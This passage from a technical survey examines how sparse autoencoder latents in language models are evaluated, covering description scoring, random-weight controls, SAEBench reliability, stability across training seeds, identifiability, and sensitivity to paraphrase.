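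Inserting the tokens made between 45% and 90% of the latents more active. That range counts effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and takes the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations reported in the main results, the effect was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) for 23–66% of latents. This is strong evidence that many of them respond to wording, but it doesn't show that they respond only to wording, since a model might reasonably treat "therefore" as a sign that an inference is coming.

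For the latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected and write counterexamples, over up to ten rounds. They were looking for two kinds of failure:

- text without reasoning that activated the latent more than half as strongly as the strongest original reasoning text
- a paraphrase of the original reasoning that activated it less than a twentieth as strongly as that strongest text

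Gemini classified none of the 248 latents examined as a genuine reasoning latent, and classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. One false alarm was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay".

The result of zero is less decisive than it sounds. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement, and the main results don't include a latent already known to be genuine, so they don't show that a genuine latent would pass. The definition is also strict, since it requires that a latent's activation not depend on reasoning phrases or style. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could combine reasoning with the phrases that usually accompany it. So they have good evidence against calling these individual latents "reasoning", but not against the model having internal features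 for reasoning.

They also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B. The summary of the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports little effect on benchmark performance. However, accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another. Amplifying these latents clearly affected the output, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they represent reasoning, because amplifying many other directions strongly enough could also disrupt the model.

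### Latents with more than one meaning

A description can capture one of a latent's meanings and miss another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. If it fires on one token in 10,000, a small random sample may contain no mention of either. The description "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, because the scorer could correctly answer "no" every time.

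The paper proposes that latents should be atomic interpretable units, the basic pieces from which people build explanations. It sets five requirements for a dictionary: each latent has one meaning, no two latents share a meaning, the latents cover all the relevant concepts, every latent gets used, and only a few are active at once.

To test for a single meaning, Zhang and Wang show a scorer three texts, one each from the low, middle and high part of the latent's activation range. The scorer has to rank them by activation using only the description, so guessing succeeds one time in six. This catches mistakes that yes-or-no tests miss. In an artificial test, they compared correct descriptions with ones that swapped the triggers for middle and high activation. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but on detection and fuzzing-style tests it scored higher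 for at most 22.

A low ranking score could mean that a latent has two meanings, or that it has one that the explainer described badly. To tell which, an auditor could group the activating texts by subject and score the description on each group.

Zhang and Wang ran the test on more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 latents, and grouped the latents by their average share of the total activation. The quarter with the largest share scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and didn't appear for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs, but the latents that contribute most to the code may have slightly worse descriptions than the dictionary-wide average.

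They also found latents with different descriptions but similar effects. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount. Both descriptions could pass a detection test, but citing only one to explain the effect would make it look specific to "the" or to possessives. An auditor can check for such cases by comparing a latent's direction with the others in the dictionary before treating its description as the reason for an effect.

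## Comparing scores with random controls

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores each description on 14 texts, only four of which activate the latent. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, so the same strategy would score 50%. A description score of 0.80 is therefore modest on SAEBench's test but fairly good on Korznikov and colleagues' test.

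An SAE that learned nothing about the model's features might still score better than guessing, because text has patterns of its own and a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has many chances to match a concept by luck. To estimate how much these causes contribute to a score, researchers run the same test on a random control, which is an SAE or a language model with some learned part replaced by random numbers.

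### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of control, trained on the same 500 million tokens:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder still learns when each latent should activate.
- **Frozen encoder:** random, fixed weights determine which activations each latent responds to. Only its threshold and its direction are learned.
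- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The controls scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In the probing test, a simple classifier predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. In the causal editing test, RAVEL, researchers copy some latents' values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

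Each of those figures comes from whichever control did best on that test. No single control matched the ordinary SAE on everything, as these results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
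| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, since it would change no facts. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is barely better. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so we can conclude little from a control that matches them there.

Across all models and layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. It is therefore a little too strong to say that random controls "match" ordinary SAEs. But an SAE with random directions gets most of an ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing on the probing test, so that advantage is not proof of learned features.

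A description score depends on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines, and both decoder controls have trained encoders. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for descriptions, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The 0.87 result shows that a latent can have a good description without a learned direction, but not that random activation patterns are just as easy to describe.

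### Whether the soft-frozen SAE still learns

A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its original, and 37 degrees is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Random directions there are almost perpendicular to any given feature. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards the feature would raise that to about 0.68.

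Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a latent with a similarity of 0.68 could still follow the feature fairly well. For comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts latents from two SAEs as a match at a similarity of 0.7 or above.

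Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit, a similarity of at least 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. With the same kind of random directions fixed completely, the scores were 0.56 for causal editing and 0.67 for probing. Movement therefore did not improve probing, but a small amount of it produced most of the gain in causal editing. The objection seems right for causal editing, where the soft-frozen SAE appears to have learned a little rather than nothing.

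Korznikov and colleagues chose this control because ordinary SAEs may learn in a similar way. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE still had most of its directions close to their random starting points, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. If an SAE can get most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to its starting directions, a good benchmark should show whether it later found better ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict on SAEs.

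### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another control randomises the language model but trains the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. They also used the models' weights from before training. In another control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation.

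For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the model that received random vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in the smallest models. This fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

This is probably because a random model still produces similar activations each time "lease" appears. A latent can activate on that word and be described accurately, even though the model has learned nothing about leases. SAEs for trained models have many such latents too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that many latents in a public set of SAEs mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. It proposes giving the SAE a separate fixed term for each token so that its latents can represent the context instead.

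Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. They claim only that average description scores can miss what SAEs find in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

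Karvonen and colleagues responded with a wider set of tests on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did much better than those for the untrained model at probing and at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Their description scores were only slightly higher, and they did worse on a test called TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their description results may differ from Heap and colleagues' because they used detection instead of fuzzing. This is probably not the whole explanation, since Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random models.

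Part of the probing gap also comes from the language models themselves. A probe on the original activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one, so the trained model's activations held more information for an SAE to capture. Still, both groups found that description scores barely differ between trained and untrained models. An auditor who finds a latent that responds to "tenant" and "lessee" has learned something about the text, but perhaps little about how the model understands contracts.

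Some measures distinguish trained SAEs from random controls better than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that, in tests on image models, scores for matching latents to labelled concepts fell clearly when untrained SAEs or random activations replaced trained SAEs. Two other common measures hardly changed, and a third was inflated for the untrained SAE.

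### Why passing a control is not enough

A test can reject every random control and still accept latents whose labels are misleading. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment on four SAEs for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as usual.

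For each SAE, they tried four null controls, meaning candidates that should fail the test: a random direction, a scrambled latent, a noisy copy of a real latent, and a latent that almost never activated. The test rejected all 16. But these were fairly easy to reject, because even the noisy copies kept little of the original latents' association with a token.

The researchers then took the 150 latents with the strongest associations in each SAE and removed each one's contribution on new text. If a label described its latent's role, this should harm predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents they could test fully, 45% passed. They also tested other latents with similar activation rates and strengths on the same tokens, and only 0.5% of those passed. A strong association was useful evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the strongly associated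 latents they fully tested didn't show one.

Some of those failures may be due to the ablation test itself. To check, the researchers removed directions chosen because they should affect a particular token. For Pythia-410M, these directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers couldn't use them to validate the test. For Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the chosen directions, and 40% of the real latents passed. Dividing 40% by 90% suggests that about 44% of those latents have the expected effect. The true share could be higher, since real latents may have weaker effects than the chosen directions, making them harder to detect.

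The result also depends on the intervention. When the researchers activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A latent that fails one test may therefore still have the effect its label describes.

### What SAEBench measures

Researchers who want to improve SAEs need scores that show which of two SAEs is better. SAEBench has become the standard set. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs on eight measures:

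| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the patched model predicts, compared with zero ablation |
| Description score | How well descriptions predict which texts activate the latents |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can predict a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter feature other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone |
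| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact |

For SCR, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then remove the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced group. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, and a classifier trained without the bias would reach 95%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5.

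For TPP, researchers train a separate classifier for each of several professions and remove the latents most closely linked to one profession. If the attorney classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18. Scores on both tests depend on how many latents researchers remove, so "TPP top-50" means they removed 50.

SAEs that reconstructed activations better didn't reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other types but did best on absorption, probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

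### Whether the scores are reliable

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. One of them, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation.

Chanin began by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs, each tested once, is

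$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s\sqrt{2}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, and $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, gives 95% confidence while allowing for the small number of runs.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
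| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP top-50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score. The description score is much steadier because SAEBench averages it over 1,000 latents, even though van der Ben and colleagues found that individual latents' scores vary a lot between draws.

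The gap of 0.03 in description scores between the ordinary SAE and the frozen controls exceeds the 0.016 threshold, but Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 latents per SAE. If the noise comes mainly from which latents the test draws, the threshold for 200 latents is √5 times as large, or about 0.036, and the gap is below it. The gap of 0.03 on one-latent probing is also below its threshold of 0.035. With five latents, the ordinary SAE's lead of 0.05 exceeds the threshold of 0.012.

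The thresholds also don't account for differences between training runs. Two SAEs trained by the same method from different seeds can differ by far more than 0.004 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE at layer 12.

#### Scores during training

Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed both fell with more training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR top-10 fell for two of the four SAEs. These declines are a strong reason to suspect the metrics, but they aren't conclusive on their own, because training for sparsity can cause absorption, and concepts might really become harder to separate.

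For 12 Matryoshka SAEs with small differences in design, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than noise. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. On several other scores, including one-latent sparse probing, a different design won with each of the three training seeds, so a researcher who trained each design once could easily choose one by luck.

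#### Agreement with known features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, a set of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, to test whether a score measures quality. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. A tree might run from "animal" to "dog" to "poodle". Features with the same parent are never active together, and some features are much more common than others.

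Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and paired their latents with the true features. The average cosine similarity of the pairs directly measures each SAE's quality, so a good benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order.

Sparse probing did this fairly well. Its rank correlation with true quality was 0.48 to 0.87 on features common enough for the SAEs to learn, and not strongly positive on features that were too rare. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, while the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a poor SAE more easily than it can rank good ones.

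TPP top-10 had a correlation of −0.03. It did better on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a good score should show no relationship. SCR top-10 had a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. This makes the untrained model's win on TPP less puzzling and weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, although they still lead on absorption, probing and RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version of sparse probing, so their frozen controls would be worth running on sae-probes.

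The synthetic data contain no language, so Chanin couldn't use them to check description scores or RAVEL. The 0.016 threshold for description scores therefore shows how repeatable the scores are, but not whether a higher score means a better SAE.

### Adding controls to a score

A researcher can add controls to almost any score as follows:

1. Decide what the score should be evidence for, and choose a control that lacks it:

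| If a good score should depend on | Compare with |
|---|---|
| When the latents learned to activate | An SAE with a frozen random encoder |
| The latents' learned directions | An SAE with frozen random directions |
| What the language model learned | An SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model |
| One latent's particular concept | Latents with similar activation rates and strengths, tested on the same concept |

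2. Give the control the same training text, width and L0, and test it with the same texts, scorer and number of latents.
3. Write down in advance which result would defeat the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) sets such a rule for a method that uses SAE codes to match items between collections. The claim in the title would stand if the SAE clearly beat a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary came within noise in at least eight, the paper would credit the way the method weights rare latents instead.
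4. Include a positive control, such as a perfect dictionary on artificial data, to make sure that a good candidate can pass.
5. Repeat the test with about five seeds and calculate the smallest reliable difference. To compare training methods, also train each SAE from at least three seeds.
6. Report the control's score next to the SAE's, along with the share of the possible improvement that the SAE achieved:

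$$\frac{\text{SAE's score} - \text{control's score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{control's score}}$$

For description scores of 0.90 and 0.87, this is 0.03/0.13, or 23%.

An auditor with a single latent can compare its score with the scores of individual latents from the control. Suppose the "legal language" latent has a detection score of 0.90, and 50 of 1,000 latents from a frozen-encoder SAE score at least as well. A random latent would do this well 5% of the time. If the auditor tried ten latents and kept the best-scoring one, the fair comparison is with the best of ten random latents, which would reach 0.90 about 40% of the time.

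## Testing whether a feature stays the same

Even if the "legal language" latent outperforms its random controls, the auditor still doesn't know whether another training run would have produced it, whether it stays active when someone rewords the lease, or whether it still works after a developer modifies the model. A latent can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### Training the SAE again

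The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights, and the order of the latents depends on it too. Latent 500 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another, or to nothing at all. To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to match their latents, usually by cosine similarity. Suppose SAE A has two latents, SAE B has two, and their similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
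| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. A simpler method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if several latents share the same one. The two methods give almost the same answer on real SAEs.

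Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They ran a matching algorithm twice, once on the latents' directions and once on their encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. About 30% of latents were shared between seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as they compared more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in one Pythia SAE had no match in any of eight others.

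Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear. In one of the Pythia SAEs, a latent described as responding to words common in formal and legal language had a detection score of 0.91. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and a description about punctuation and connecting words.

The overlap fell as the dictionary widened or $k$ increased, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

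Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and counted, for each latent, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained one with a similar direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Just over half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average is much higher than the 30% Paulo and Belrose found, but their SAEs were wider and were trained on a different model and part of the layer, and their latents had to match on encoder weights as well.

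Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of these unstable latents from 5.3% to 11.8%. Longer training reduced the share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained less of the variance.

Unstable latents were mostly about surface form, such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even after allowing for how rarely they fire. They also weren't random, since the unstable latents from one run pointed into much the same subspace as those from another. This suggests that the SAEs had divided up the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for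 those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Reappearance also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which description scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the latents could still get high detection scores.

### Identifiable SAEs

Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can explain the same text differently. For example, a dictionary might contain two perpendicular directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and two directions between them, $d_3 = (0.89, 0.45)$ and $d_4 = (0.45, 0.89)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ equals $d_1 + d_2$ and also about $0.75\,d_3 + 0.75\,d_4$. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the training loss doesn't favor either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses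 a similar construction to prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes.

They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would always give

$$D \approx D'\,\Pi^{\mathsf T} \quad\text{and}\quad z \approx \Pi\,z'$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two dictionaries, $z$ and $z'$ are the codes for the same activation, and $\Pi$ only reorders latents and flips signs. Their main theorem says this holds if the reconstruction error is low, the data are varied enough, and the dictionary satisfies

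$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$ and every code $z$ that combines latents active on either of two typical inputs. In other words, no such combination may nearly cancel out. The example in the plane breaks this rule, because subtracting one of its codes from the other gives a code that isn't zero but has a reconstruction of zero. While checking their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied data was too weak, and they replaced it.

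They then changed the TopK SAE in three ways. Latents can take negative values, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. A training penalty keeps latents that compete on the same input close to perpendicular. In one version, the encoder also refines the code over five steps.

On artificial data with random directions, the full version was almost perfectly stable. For an average input, 99.7% of the latents active in either of two runs were active in both, compared with 11% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Real activations from Pythia-160M gave a less tidy result:

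| SAE, $k = 40$ | Squared error | Active latents in common | Average similarity of matched directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 40% | 0.81 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 63% | 0.87 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 53% | 0.86 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 38% | 0.80 |

At an overlap of 40%, about 23 of the 40 active latents have their counterpart active in the other SAE. Allowing negative values raises the count to about 31. Neither the penalty nor the better encoder improved on that. The version with the lowest reconstruction error was the least stable.

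Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the true features, since two different accounts of one mechanism can't both be right. This applies to the dictionary as a whole, and a latent that appears in only one run may still match a real feature that the other runs missed. In theory, a single true list of features would leave little room for disagreement. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of directions from one list, and that the features occur in enough combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents. But real SAEs have reconstruction errors and probably too few latents, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two runs will agree.

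Agreement between runs isn't sufficient either, because the runs share a training objective and can all make the same mistake. Hedging and absorption both lower the training loss, so they could recur in every run. Nelson and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features, or that its stability extends beyond the kind of data it was trained on.

### Rewording the text

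A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it stays active when someone rewords a text that activates it without changing the meaning:

$$S_i = P(\text{latent } i \text{ is active on } x' \mid \text{it is active on } x)$$

where $x'$ is a random rewording of $x$. The idea comes from a slightly different test. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 extracts that activated a latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The share of new texts that activated the latent was its score. They left out the written description, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

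In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 latents had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain this. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. A latent can therefore have a high-scoring description and still fail to activate on many texts that fit that description.

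Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a given width, it was slightly higher in SAEs with a higher L0. Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents with too few examples and those that stopped firing on shortened extracts, which removed 79% of latents in the widest SAEs.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used actual paraphrases and found the opposite effect of L0. GPT-4o reworded short web texts, and people checked that the meaning had survived. Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three active budgets, using three seeds for each. They then measured the sensitivity of infrequent latents, meaning those active on 0.5–5% of a separate sample:

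| Setting | Sensitivity, averaged over the other settings |
|---|---|
| $k = 32$ | 0.645 |
| $k = 64$ | 0.591 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.497 |
| 3,072 latents | 0.575 |
| 6,144 latents | 0.589 |
| 12,288 latents | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points, while width hardly affected it. Over the same range of $k$, the squared reconstruction error of the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose $k$ by reconstruction error, or by how easily the SAE can be certified, would have picked the least sensitive SAEs.

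The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues compared autoencoders whose widths differed 16-fold, while the widths in Huang and colleagues' study differed only fourfold. Tian and colleagues also took most of their examples from each latent's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues included weak activations, which are the first to disappear. A latent may also be more likely to fire somewhere in a new text by chance when L0 is higher.

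Huang and colleagues' test has limitations. They trained the SAE on single tokens but ran it on the average of the activations of all the tokens in a text. They also excluded latents that fired on less than 0.5% of the sample, so their "infrequent" latents aren't the rarest. In the widest SAEs with $k = 128$, this cutoff removed about three-quarters of the live latents.

### The margin at the TopK cutoff

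A TopK SAE can drop a latent whose score has barely changed. Suppose $k = 3$, and the auditor rewords "The tenant shall pay the rent monthly" as "The tenant has to pay rent every month". The latents and their scores are invented:

| Latent | Original score | Margin | Reworded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 5.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Money | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Obligation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.15 |
| Regular events | 1.1 | not active | 1.3 |

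An active latent's margin is its score minus the highest score that missed the cutoff, here 1.1. The "obligation" latent's score falls by only 0.05, but "regular events" overtakes it and takes the third place. Someone reading the list of active latents would conclude that the model no longer registered an obligation. In general, if $m$ is a latent's margin and $\eta$ is the change in that margin caused by rewording, then

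$$P(\text{dropout}) = P(\eta < -m)$$

The smaller the margin, the smaller the change needed. Huang and colleagues sorted the active latents in one of their settings (12,288 latents, $k = 128$) into eight equal groups by margin. Five of the groups show the pattern:

| Margin on the original text | Share that dropped out after rewording |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% |
| 0.34–0.56 | 83.0% |
| 0.88–1.31 | 44.7% |
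| 2.1–4.5 | 8.0% |
| Above 4.5 | 0.6% |

Across all eight groups, about half of the latents dropped out. Huang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.73 for predicting dropout from the margin at this layer, and 0.75–0.85 at six other layers. The eight groups imply an AUC of about 0.90, so the 0.73 presumably covers a different set of latents.

On any one text, sorting latents by margin gives the same order as sorting them by score, so the table largely shows that weak activations are fragile. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, where latents don't compete for places and each only has to exceed its own threshold. In that SAE, 61.8% of the latents nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

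Part of the fall in sensitivity at larger $k$ may come from counting more weak activations, rather than from the same latents becoming less reliable. A larger $k$ can keep a latent with a given score active, as $k = 4$ would have done for the "obligation" latent in the example, but it also includes weaker latents, which lower the average sensitivity. The scores near the cutoff also get closer together. The gap between the last latent included and the first one excluded was less than 0.01 in 10% of texts at $k = 32$ and in 54% at $k = 128$.

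### Repairing the ranking

Huang and colleagues tried to make latents survive rewording by adding a term to the training loss. For each latent active on the original text, training compares its score on the paraphrase, $a_i(x')$, with $B(x')$, a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)\bigr]$$

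Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the ordinary reconstruction loss, $\lambda$ is 0.004 and $\gamma$ is 0.01. The penalty applies only when a latent falls to about the level of those eight scores or lower, so it makes dropout less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They chose these settings on one set of texts and tested them on 856 others. The sensitivity of infrequent latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while the squared error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. A cruder fix, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, quadrupled the error and made infrequent latents less sensitive.

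The gain did not carry over well to other models. It was 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93, and −0.8 on Gemma-2-9B. More seriously, much of the improvement may come from latents firing more readily in general rather than following the meaning more closely. Huang and colleagues checked how often a latent that was active on one text was also active on a paraphrase of a different text. For infrequent latents, the repair raised this rate from 45% to 51% and the rate on the correct paraphrase from 69% to 76%, so the difference between the two hardly changed.

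The choice of texts affected sensitivity about as much as the repair did. The same unrepaired SAEs had a sensitivity of 0.585 on the texts used to choose the settings and 0.467 on the new ones, so sensitivity figures are comparable only if they come from the same texts.

### Latents that should respond to wording

Low sensitivity is not always a fault. A latent for the word "shall" should switch off when the paraphrase says "has to". Other latents may track formality, spelling or sentence structure, which a model needs to predict the next word. Huang and colleagues accept this and leave open whether the latents that dropped out represented concepts that a reader would miss. Their published examples of dropouts identify each latent only by its number, so readers can't tell from them whether the latent should have switched off.

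The auditor should test a latent against its description. If the description is "contractual obligation", the rewordings should keep the obligation but change the words. If it is "the word *shall*", they should keep that word and change everything else. The auditor should also include small edits that change the meaning, such as "the tenant may pay the rent monthly". A latent for obligation should be inactive on that sentence, and one that stays active is probably responding to the topic.
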